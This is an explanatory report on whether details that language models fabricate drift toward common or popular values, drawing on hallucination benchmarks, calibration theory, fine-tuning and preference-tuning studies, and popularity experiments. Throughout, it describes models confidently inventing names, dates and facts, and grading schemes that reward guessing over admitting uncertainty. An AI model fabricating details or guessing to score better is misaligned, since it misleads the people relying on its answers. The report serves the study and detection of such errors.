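# Do details fabricated by language models fall back on common values, and can that expose them?

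## What fabricated details and default values are

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. When a question calls for a fact the model lacks, it often answers anyway with a fabricated detail, which is a specific name, date, number or source that is false or does not exist. Fabricated details may lean toward common or habitual values, and if they do, that might help a reader catch them.

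Suppose someone asks a model who first surveyed the lichens of a small Scottish island, and the model replies: "Dr. Margaret Ellis made the first full survey in 1987. She recorded 142 species and published the list in the Journal of Island Botany." Suppose also that a schoolteacher called Ishbel Gillies made the survey in 1974, counted 117 species and printed her list in a local newsletter. Then the name, year, species count and source in the model's answer are all fabricated. Real women called Margaret Ellis exist, but none of them surveyed the island, and the journal does not exist. A reader could not tell this from the wording, because a true answer would have read much the same.

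### Fabrication, misremembering and repeated error

The wrong year could have come about in several ways. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 10,923 prompts, sorts errors by what the training data contained. In a Type A error, the data contained the correct fact but the model still got it wrong. This would be the case if the newsletter giving 1974 had been in the data. In a Type B error, the data contained the wrong fact, perhaps from a travel website that gives 1987, or a fact that became false out of context. In a Type C error, the data contained neither the right nor the wrong fact, and the model over-generalised. The scheme classes Type C as fabrication. An answer can be both Type A and Type B. For example, the training data may include both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that give his birthplace as Kenya.

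The team searched training text for the sources of errors, and what it found varied with the subject. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was often in the training text. Some of the same models also described meetings between famous people whose lives never overlapped. The two names seldom appeared together in any document, so these meetings usually had no visible source. These attributions are rough because the team searched public collections of text as stand-ins when a model's makers had not released its training data, and because a search for matching words misses facts that a document only implies.

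The types also correspond only loosely to whether the model lacks a fact. A date that occurs once in a huge body of text may leave no usable trace in the model, and then a Type A error is as much a guess as a Type C error. Type B errors should be kept separate. If people have copied 1987 from website to website, the value is common because the mistake spread, and a model that repeats it provides no evidence of how models fill gaps. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) excludes from "hallucination" any false answer that agrees with the training data.

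Their benchmark also includes a very pure case of fabrication, in which there is no fact to misremember. They recombined parts of real names to invent animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then asked models to describe them. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o treated the invented thing as real 66% of the time, and Llama-3.1-405B did so 11% of the time.

### Opposed meanings of "confabulation"

Some researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination", but they disagree on what it means. The word comes from medicine, where it describes false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive.

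*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that it changes with things that should not matter, such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The definition excludes consistent errors learned from bad training data, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. It suits the paper's method, semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to one question vary in meaning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes confabulations as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent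 across repeated answers.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use "confabulation" only for errors that persist. They put each question to a model in up to 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and sampling settings. They call an error a confabulation if every version fails and the model never expresses doubt. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the puzzle in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark, although they know it was Noah. The sotorasib error is therefore a confabulation in the 2024 paper and a semantic illusion in the 2026 one, and Yarin Gal is an author of both.

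The definitions overlap more than that example suggests. Imagine asking for the year of the lichen survey over and over, in every phrasing:

| Answers (the truth is 1974) | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1974, 1987, 1974, 1991 | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| 1987, 1991, 1979, 1983 | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| 1987, 1987, 1987, 1987 | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

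The last row matters most for the study of defaults. A model that defaults strongly enough to 1987 will give the same wrong year every time, even if no document contained the mistake. That answer is fabricated, but it fails the 2024 test because it is not arbitrary in the sense the test requires.

The share of errors that count as persistent depends heavily on the prompt. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and found that 36% of the questions the models got wrong were confabulations by the strict definition. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to reply "I don't know", the share fell to 4%, because the models now admitted doubt on most of those questions. Even the strict label is provisional, since another paraphrase might still bring out the right answer.

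NIST, the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" more loosely than either group. Its 2024 profile of generative AI risks applies the term to any false content a system presents confidently, and to output that contradicts the prompt or an earlier statement. A definition between these works best for the question of defaults: a model confabulates when it fluently produces fabricated details, whether they change from one answer to the next or stay the same.

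### Priors, sampling and defaults

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can produce the year 1987 one time and 1991 the next. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero, the most likely token is always picked. At one, the model's probabilities are used unchanged, and higher settings make them more even.

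The prior is the probability that the model gives to each possible value before taking the particular question into account. For the lichen survey, it would be the distribution of years that the model would give for the first survey of any island. A default value is the value that a model tends to give when nothing in the question determines the answer.

Questions with no right answer show defaults most plainly. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked 18 families of openly available models for a random integer between 1 and some upper limit, and computed the probability of each integer directly rather than counting samples. The calculation adds the probabilities of the common ways to write a number in tokens. It also includes the probability that the model stops there, because otherwise the probability of "1" would include that of "17". With 30 numbers to choose from, an unbiased model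 would give each a probability of about 0.03. One version of Google's Gemma 3, with its reply already started for it as "Answer: ", gave 17 a probability of 1.000.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found a similar result by repeated sampling in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. When asked for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls. It returned 37 in 52% of calls when told not to pick 42.

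Raising the temperature does little against a default this strong. The temperature T divides a model's scores before they become probabilities. If the top two tokens differ in score by g, the odds of the first over the second are e^(g/T) to one. Jang and colleagues measured gaps above 14 on some tasks where they asked for a mixture of answers. A gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1, and still about 1,100 to one at 2, the highest setting the service allowed. A 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17.

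These experiments show that models have defaults, some of them very strong. But a random number has no correct value, so it is not a fabricated detail. The experiments therefore don't show that models fall back on the same defaults when a correct value exists but they lack it.

### Typical compared with what?

Whether 1987 is a typical year for a lichen survey depends on the baseline. The baseline could be how often the year appears in the model's training text, how many real surveys took place that year, or how often the model itself produces it. These baselines can differ widely.

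How often something appears in text differs from how often it happens because people write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone takes for granted. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that this reporting bias makes likely events scarce in text and unlikely ones plentiful. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats an example from earlier work in which news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common. Similarly, December 25 must be among the most written-about dates in English, but it is the least common birthday in the United States, according to Hoyt in *What Are the Most and Least Popular Birthdays in the U.S.?* A model that invented a birthday of December 25 would therefore have picked a date that is common in text but rare as a real birthday.

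A model's own output can differ from its training text too. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found that round numbers are especially frequent. *Rounding and magnitude*, a study of every number in that corpus and an American one, found that this pattern is stronger among larger numbers. Yet when Ansari asked models for random integers, the instruction-tuned versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants, gave multiples of 10 at most 12% as often as they would if every integer were equally likely. The untuned versions gave them about as often as chance would predict. This result may not apply to other requests. The prompt asked for a random number, and 50 does not look random; a model inventing a town's population might use round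 numbers freely.

Output can also be typical only of a model. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) lists the character name Elara Voss as a recurring GPT invention that did not appear before language models.

Even the world baseline involves choices. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) compares the ages, sexes and regions of personas generated by language models with official statistics, varying the month of the statistics and the definition of the population. It warns that when only one reference is used, the measured distance can be mistaken for a fixed property of the data. The lichen surveyor's name, Margaret, is uncommon among everyone now alive but common among Scottish women born in the 1930s, so a claim that a model invented a "typical" name means little unless it specifies the population.

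### Drift and exposure

This report examines two claims, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the other. Drift means that, across many cases, typical values make up a larger share of fabricated details than of the true details they replaced. Exposure means that a reader or a program can use typicality to tell that a particular name or year is false.

Suppose that 30% of fabricated years are typical by some fixed baseline, compared with 20% of the corresponding true years. The drift is 10 percentage points. With 1,000 fabricated years and 1,000 true ones, the difference would be more than five standard errors from zero, too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

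If a text contains 1,000 years and 100 of them are fabricated, the base rate, meaning the share of all details that are fabricated, is 10%. A rule that flags every typical year as suspect catches 30 of the 100 fabrications but also flags 180 of the 900 true years. Only one flag in seven is right, so learning that a year is typical should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that it is fabricated from 10% to about 14%, which is too small a change to expose much.

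Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false item as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For a yes-or-no sign such as "typical", with ties counted as half, the AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of false items that have the sign and the share of true items that do. A 10-point difference therefore gives 0.55, and reaching 0.9 takes an 80-point difference. AUROC doesn't depend on how common fabrications are, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but a detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false alarms if fabrications are rare.

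Medical statisticians faced this problem earlier. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies*, a 2009 paper, considers genetic markers that are more common in people with a disease. If a marker has an odds ratio of 10, the odds of carrying it are ten times as high among patients as among healthy people. If such a marker identifies 80% of patients, it also mislabels about 29% of healthy people, for an AUROC of 0.76. In the text with 1,000 years, more than three out of four flags based on a sign that strong would still be wrong.

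These calculations overstate how well typicality exposes fabrications, because they rest on the assumption that the true details in a text resemble the true details that the fabrications replaced. Often they will not. Bang and colleagues found, using questions drawn from more and less prominent Wikipedia pages, that models do better on well-known subjects than on obscure ones. The details that a model gets right may therefore come largely from famous cases, where the correct answer can also be a familiar name or a leading journal. "Margaret Ellis" may be a far more typical name than "Ishbel Gillies" but no more typical than the correct names elsewhere in the same text.

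## Why a model that lacks a fact would fall back on a common value

A model can lower its training loss on questions it cannot answer by learning which answers are common. Suppose the training data include 100 questions about the birthplaces of obscure botanists, and the model does not retain any individual botanist's birthplace. City A is the right answer to 30 of the questions, city B to 20, and each of fifty other cities to one. A model that has learned these frequencies will still have a much lower loss than one that gives every city the same probability.

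### The best answer that ignores the question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this an intelligent "blind guess". They studied fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, usually questions with the desired answers. If the first stage of training covered the subject of an example well, the model already contains useful links between question and answer. For an unfamiliar example those links are mostly missing, but the loss can still fall if the model learns to give all unfamiliar questions the same spread of answers. The best such spread is

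P_unf = arg min_P Σ L(P, s_i)

where the sum covers the unfamiliar examples, s_i is the target for the i-th of them, L is the loss, and "arg min" picks out the distribution P that makes the sum smallest. The question itself does not appear in the formula. Kang and colleagues' hypothesis is that models learn this distribution during fine-tuning and default to it when a later question is unfamiliar.

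In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss on an example is minus the log of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. If answer y is right n_y times in N examples, the total loss is −Σ n_y log P(y). Moving a small probability ε from answer z to answer y reduces this total by about ε(n_y/P(y) − n_z/P(z)). No such move reduces the loss once n_y/P(y) is the same for every answer, which happens when P(y) = n_y/N. The best blind guess therefore matches the frequencies, with 30% for city A, 20% for city B and 1% for each of the others.

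For the botanists, that guess has an average loss of 2.99, using natural logarithms. An even spread over all 52 cities would give a loss of 3.95. Doubling city A's share to 60%, by taking probability from the fifty smaller cities, would give a loss of 3.24. This kind of training therefore penalises a model for relying too heavily on the most common answer as well as for relying on it too little.

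Kang and colleagues tested their hypothesis on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. One test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. They scored each question's unfamiliarity by how little probability the model gave to the right answer before fine-tuning, and then fine-tuned two versions of the model. In both versions' training data, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across the four letters. The right answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first version's data, but in the second, half were B and half were C. On new questions, both versions favoured the right letter when the question was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first version's predictions approached 25% for each letter and the second's approached 50% B and 50% C.

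The team also compared three versions of a model on TriviaQA, a set of short-answer questions. The first learned the true answer to every question, and it answered new questions wrongly more often as they became less familiar. The second learned to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. The third learned from just as many "I don't know" examples, but these were unrelated to familiarity, and so were its "I don't know" replies to new questions.

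The multiple-choice test is the clearer evidence that a model copies frequencies, but its answers were letters rather than names or dates. The TriviaQA test shows that training on unfamiliar facts encourages fabrication, but not whether the fabricated answers were common ones. Kang and colleagues also note that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar. A model might have no information about a particular lichen survey but enough about Scottish natural history to make some surnames and decades more likely than others.

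Both multiple-choice versions started from the same pretrained model, so the frequency of letters in its original training text cannot explain why their defaults differed; the defaults followed the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. This makes it harder to judge how typical a default is by comparing it with a large body of text. If developers fine-tune a model on questions about little-known cricketers, the birthplace it gives by default may be typical of cricketers but unusual for everyone else.

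Blind guessing also appears in the first stage of training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other attributes. The models first learned how common each value was. Their loss then stayed for a long time at the level of an ideal model that has only those frequencies. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The models learned facts about individuals only after the plateau.

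Once they did, their guesses about people outside the training data stopped matching the overall frequencies. The models gave wrong values with too much confidence, though with less than they had for people they had seen. A model that contains many facts may therefore give each unfamiliar person a specific wrong value, perhaps one that belongs to somebody with a similar name, rather than guess from the overall frequencies. Zucchet and colleagues measured confidence, not which values the models chose, so their result does not show whether those values were common.

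### How often a model has to fabricate

The blind guess affects which answer a model gives. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) asked how often a model will produce falsehoods. They considered arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday.

The argument starts from Alan Turing's estimate that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If half of the lunches in a large collection of posts appear only once, about half of the lunches in future posts will be missing from the collection. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance. A calibrated language model's probabilities match how often statements occur in real text, so a calibrated model trained on these posts must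 assign about half of its probability to lunches missing from the collection. But false statements about lunches vastly outnumber true ones, and the training data offer no way to tell them apart, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

In its simplest form, the result holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

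where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and each fact has many false alternatives. Kalai and Vempala point out that this argument gives no reason for models to invent references. Most articles and books appear in many places, so few of them count as facts seen once. Invented references need another explanation, such as a model's limited capacity.

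*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the bound to models that are asked questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Corrections in the formula lower this minimum slightly, to about 18% with 100 million training examples, perfect calibration and 364 possible wrong dates for each person. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model need not get more than about 20% of birthdays wrong.

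Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) support the link. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from near zero, as the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data grew. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate.

Neither bound determines which birthday a model will invent. The 2024 paper assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true, and the 2025 paper picks each correct answer at random from equally likely options. Under that assumption, a guess of 1 January or 15 June is equally likely to be wrong, 364 times in 365. Calibration does rule out the most extreme default, because a model that gave every stranger a birthday of 1 January would assign that date far too much probability. In an informal trial,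 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Outside such examples, possible answers are rarely equally likely. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) make this point about scientific discovery, where some untested candidates are more plausible than others. They add a "frontier" of plausible candidates to the theory and show that the ratio of true to false guesses on the frontier depends on how plausible the candidates are. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model will on average make one true guess for every false one.

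By the same reasoning, the most common value is the pure guess most likely to be true, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to expose fabrications by their typicality. If new botanists come from the same population as the old ones, a guess of city A is right 30% of the time, while a guess of any one of the fifty smaller cities is right 1% of the time.

### Why grading favours a guess

A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the other gave partial credit at most. Developers who select models by these scores will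 tend to select models that guess.

The team focuses on the choice between guessing and abstaining, but the same arithmetic also applies to which value to guess. On a test about the botanists' birthplaces, always answering city A scores 30%. Sampling cities in proportion to their frequency scores only 13.5%, because the chance of a match is 0.3² + 0.2² + 50 × 0.01². Right-or-wrong grading therefore favours always giving the most common value, while ordinary training on the logarithmic loss favours reproducing the whole distribution.

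This is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not test it by training models under different grading rules. Kang and colleagues did something close to that on a small scale. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its answers receive, on multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. Abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among the four answers scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the model penalized for abstaining guessed more, and the model that wasn't penalized abstained more.

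Penalizing false claims during training also changed longer answers. Asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, Jim Henson's early puppet show, a conventionally fine-tuned model described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy called Jimmy. A model trained with the penalty replied that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which was wrong about the films but invented no characters. Across plots of books and films, the share of true claims averaged 45% for the conventional model and 80% for the penalized one.

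Kalai and colleagues propose a similar remedy for benchmarks, in which the instructions state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing city A has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so "I don't know" becomes the better reply.

### How a familiar name can suppress a refusal

Models that haven't been trained to refuse rarely decline to answer. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked several older open models to list works by people who did not exist. The Pythia models never abstained. The smaller ones often fell back on their own earlier text, repeating items already on their list. Invented items made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and more than 30% from larger ones.

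Developers now fine-tune chat models to decline some questions, and researchers have found part of how the models do so. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, each active in only a few contexts. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They found one feature that was active almost only for known entities, such as LeBron James, and another that was active almost only for unknown ones, such as Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

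The team then changed the strength of these features while a chat model responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, strengthening the unknown-entity feature produced a refusal almost every time, and removing it made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model then invented details about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without the change. A larger Gemma 2 model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

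These features respond to the entity, not to the particular fact in question. Two right answers were enough for an entity to count as known, so a model could lack many other facts about it. One way fabrication could start is that the name of a famous island suppresses a refusal even though the model has no information about the island's lichens, so the answer has to come from a prior. Ferrando and colleagues' experiments concern whether a model answers at all, and did not measure whether the invented details were common.

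### How preference tuning can sharpen a prior

Calibration often worsens after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. One possible cause is preference tuning, which trains a model toward answers that people or reward models rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human raters have a typicality bias, meaning they favour familiar and predictable text even when it is no better.

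They write the reward for answer y as r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y). Here u(y) is the answer's true usefulness, p(y) is its probability under the model before preference tuning, and α is the strength of the bias. Tuning seeks a new distribution q that earns a high average reward without moving too far from p, and a number β sets the penalty for moving. The best solution is proportional to p(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Substituting the reward turns the bias into an extra power of p:

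q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × e^(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so tuning raises their old probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. When α equals β, γ is 2, which has the same effect on these answers as a temperature of 0.5. A more accurate reward model would not remove this effect, because the bias is in the preferences it learns.

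The team tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses from a dataset in which people had rated both correctness and helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. When one response was more probable than the other by one standard deviation, the odds that raters found it more helpful were 42% to 47% higher, depending on which untuned model was used to calculate the probabilities. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65.

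These numbers do not measure how much tuning sharpens a prior over names or dates. The team averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens of each response, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so the estimates of α cannot be used in it directly. Raters may also prefer more probable text because it is clearer, which is a good reason. The formula applies to fabricated details only if raters cannot tell which value is right. A rater who looked up the lichen survey would prefer 1974 to 1987, but one who did not would have little reason to choose between them. In such cases, raters could favor a familiar-sounding surname or journal. This is a plausible extension of the theory, but the experiment compared whole responses and did not isolate invented details.

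Tuned models can give the same answer almost every time, even when many answers are equally good. In a test from *Verbalized Sampling*, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 of the 100 times it was asked to name a US state. When the prompt asked for several answers with their probabilities, California came up 5 times in 100 and the model named 20 different states, so the default depended heavily on the wording of the request. Jang and colleagues found heavy repetition when they asked models for random numbers, and they blame instruction tuning. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models don't always collapse onto a few answers, and that some give answers that are too varied on some datasets.

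### What broad and sharp priors imply for detection

In the botanist example, sharpening the distribution makes samples agree much more often. Suppose a model's prior is 30% for city A, 20% for city B and 1% for each of fifty other cities. Suppose also that each city is a single token and that the true birthplaces follow the same frequencies. At a temperature of 1, two samples agree 13.5% of the time. At 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales, so city A rises to 0.09/0.135, or about 67%, and two samples agree about 53% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the model always answers city A.

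| Temperature | Chance of answering A | Two samples agree | A's share of wrong answers | A's share of the truths they replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 13.5% | 24% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 63% | 14% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last two columns show no drift toward city A at a temperature of 1. The guess and the truth are then independent draws from the same distribution, so the model is as likely to guess city A when the truth is another city as to guess that city when the truth is A. City A is therefore exactly as common among the errors as among the truths they replaced. A model guessing this way produces many common values, but only because they are common among the truths too. Drift could arise if low temperature or preference tuning sharpened the prior, or if the prior came from a different population, such as the cricketers in the fine-tuning data. Experiments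 are needed to show whether real models' wrong answers are more common values than the right ones.

A broad prior produces varied fabrications, which repeated sampling should catch. At a temperature of 1, five guesses about one botanist all match only 0.3% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 13%, and at zero the guesses never differ. Raising the temperature makes guesses vary more, but when Ivgi and colleagues raised it for Pythia-12B, the model produced more hallucinations and fewer correct facts. Answers that would otherwise be correct would then vary more too, making variation a less reliable sign of error.

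A model with a sharp prior gives the same default each time, so typicality should be more useful than disagreement between repeated answers. If a model places 100 obscure botanists in city A when only 30 came from there, the excess is obvious across the whole set, though a single answer of "city A" remains weak evidence. Typicality and disagreement should therefore catch different errors, but neither would catch a fabricated value that is both repeated and rare, such as a small town that the model confidently gives as the birthplace of one botanist and nobody else.

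## Experiments on factual questions: are wrong answers more popular than right ones?

Models' wrong answers are much more popular than the right ones on some questions, but on others the difference is small or reversed. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared each wrong answer with the right answer it replaced, which is necessary to measure drift towards popular answers. The drift was strong when models named basketball players' birthplaces, and much weaker and less consistent when they named film directors or song performers.

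### Directors, performers and birthplaces

The questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. GPT-3.5 Turbo (an early ChatGPT model) and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered without access to any source, all at a temperature of zero.

The team measured popularity by sitelinks, roughly the number of Wikipedia language editions that have a page on a person or place. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's subject and the answer. About 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones, depending on the type of question.

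| | Film directors | Song performers | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's errors: median sitelinks of the true answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| ChatGPT's errors: median sitelinks of the wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| ChatGPT's errors: different answers as a share of all wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |
| Five open models: share of wrong answers more popular than the truth | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |

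If each guess were another draw from the distribution of true answers, a wrong answer would be more popular than the right one 50% of the time, or slightly less because of ties. The birthplace errors are far above this benchmark, while the director and performer errors are close to it, with some models above and some below. So "up to 70% of wrong answers are more popular" describes strong drift toward popular answers on one type of question, and a share of 40% shows no such drift.

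ChatGPT's wrong directors were much less popular than the true ones, but this result is hard to interpret. The model got 94% of the film questions right, so the median of 5 comes from only about 830 errors. Sitelinks are also a poor measure for invented people, because a director who does not exist has no Wikipedia page, however common the name. When Ni and colleagues prepared data for a later part of their study, they gave a popularity of zero to any answer they could not find. If they did the same here, fabricated names would have lowered the median. A model could then drift strongly toward common first names and surnames, and its answers would still look obscure by this measure.

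Some of the errors may be mix-ups rather than guesses. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model might confuse two people it associates with a film, naming the producer instead of the director. In the open models, 5% to 10% of wrong directors appeared alongside the film in more Wikipedia articles than the true director did. For birthplaces, the figure was 33% to 47%. A city can appear alongside a player because the player's team is based there, so some of the shift toward big cities may come from confusing a workplace with a birthplace.

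### Why birthplaces drift more

Ni and colleagues link the stronger drift toward popular answers on birthplaces to ignorance. ChatGPT got only 35% of the birthplaces right, compared with 72% of the performers and 94% of the directors. But based on their figures, ignorance does not seem to be the whole explanation. Llama 3 8B got 72% of the directors right and Qwen2.5 7B got 21%, yet in both models 56% of the wrong directors were more popular than the right ones. The drift also varied between types of question where accuracy was similarly low. Qwen2.5 7B got 12% of the performers right, and 60% of its wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B got 13% and 10% of the birthplaces right, and for them the share was 69% and 78%, respectively.

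The number of plausible answers may matter more. ChatGPT's roughly 8,700 wrong birthplaces included about 1,150 different cities, an average of between seven and eight uses per city. It used each wrong director only about 1.3 times on average.

A simple example shows how this could produce drift. Suppose city A is 20 times as likely as town B before the player's name is taken into account. If a clue in the name favours B by five to one, A is still ahead by four to one, and at a temperature of zero the model answers A. Now suppose director A is only twice as likely as director B. An equally strong clue puts B ahead by 2.5 to one. Film titles also contain more clues than players' names do, because they often hint at a language, a genre or a decade. A model with no definite information about the films would therefore spread its guesses over many directors, while its guesses about players would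 repeat the same cities.

This would extend the idea of the blind guess to partly familiar questions, but it is still a conjecture. Ni and colleagues did not vary the number of plausible answers while holding everything else constant. A better test might ask for the country, city and hospital where the same people were born.

A popular answer is not necessarily suspicious, even where drift is strong. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question type with reported medians, the median wrong answer was less popular than the median right one. Llama 3 8B's wrong birthplaces, for example, had a median of 149 sitelinks, compared with 191 for its right ones. The exception was ChatGPT on birthplaces, with medians of 186 for wrong answers and 132 for right ones. When Ni and colleagues used popularity to adjust a model's confidence, the most useful measure was how often the answer appeared alongside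 the subject, and appearing together more often counted in the answer's favour.

### Confidence in popular errors

A popular wrong answer would be more dangerous if the model also gave it with more confidence. Ni and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between confidence and each measure of popularity, controlling for the other measures.

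The models' confidence in wrong answers about directors and performers rose with the number of articles that mention both the subject and the answer. This held for all six models, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.50 for directors and 0.14 to 0.66 for performers. It did not hold for birthplaces, where the three models in this analysis had correlations between −0.10 and 0.04.

The popularity of the answer itself predicted confidence less consistently. The five open models were more confident in wrong directors who were more popular, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.31, but in ChatGPT the correlation was −0.11. For performers, the correlations ranged from about zero to 0.21. They were weakest for birthplaces, the questions with the most drift, where they ranged from −0.10 to 0.10. Ni and colleagues point out that nearly all the wrong cities were popular, which leaves little variation in popularity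 to correlate with confidence, and that few articles mention both a player and a city.

The measure of confidence may also favour familiar names. If a model gives "Los" a probability of 0.3 and then "Angeles" a probability of 0.99, its average confidence is about 0.65, although the probability of the whole answer is only about 0.3. An obscure name with a less predictable second half would score lower even if the model gave the whole name the same probability. Some of the correlation could therefore reflect how easily a model completes a well-known name.

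The correlation between co-occurrence and confidence in wrong directors was no weaker in larger models. It was 0.20, 0.22 and 0.23 across the three sizes of Qwen2.5.

### Changing the popularity of the options

Ni and colleagues describe their findings as correlational. They had no access to the models' training data, and popular answers differ from obscure ones in many ways besides popularity. An experiment can better test whether popularity is the cause by changing how popular the wrong answers are while keeping the question the same.

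*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on 12,210 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers to each question, some famous and some obscure. Fixed rules then selected three of them for each of three versions of the question, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. In the first version all three wrong answers were more popular than the right one, in the second all three were less popular, and in the third they were selected at random.

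Models might choose famous wrong answers only because those answers are more plausible. To check this, the team had GPT-4o rate the plausibility of the wrong answers. The ratings correlated only weakly with page views (0.19 to 0.23), which counts against this explanation, though the check relies on one model's ratings. Page views were also a fair proxy for familiarity, since their correlation with the probability a model gave to the name on its own averaged 0.70 across the 22 models.

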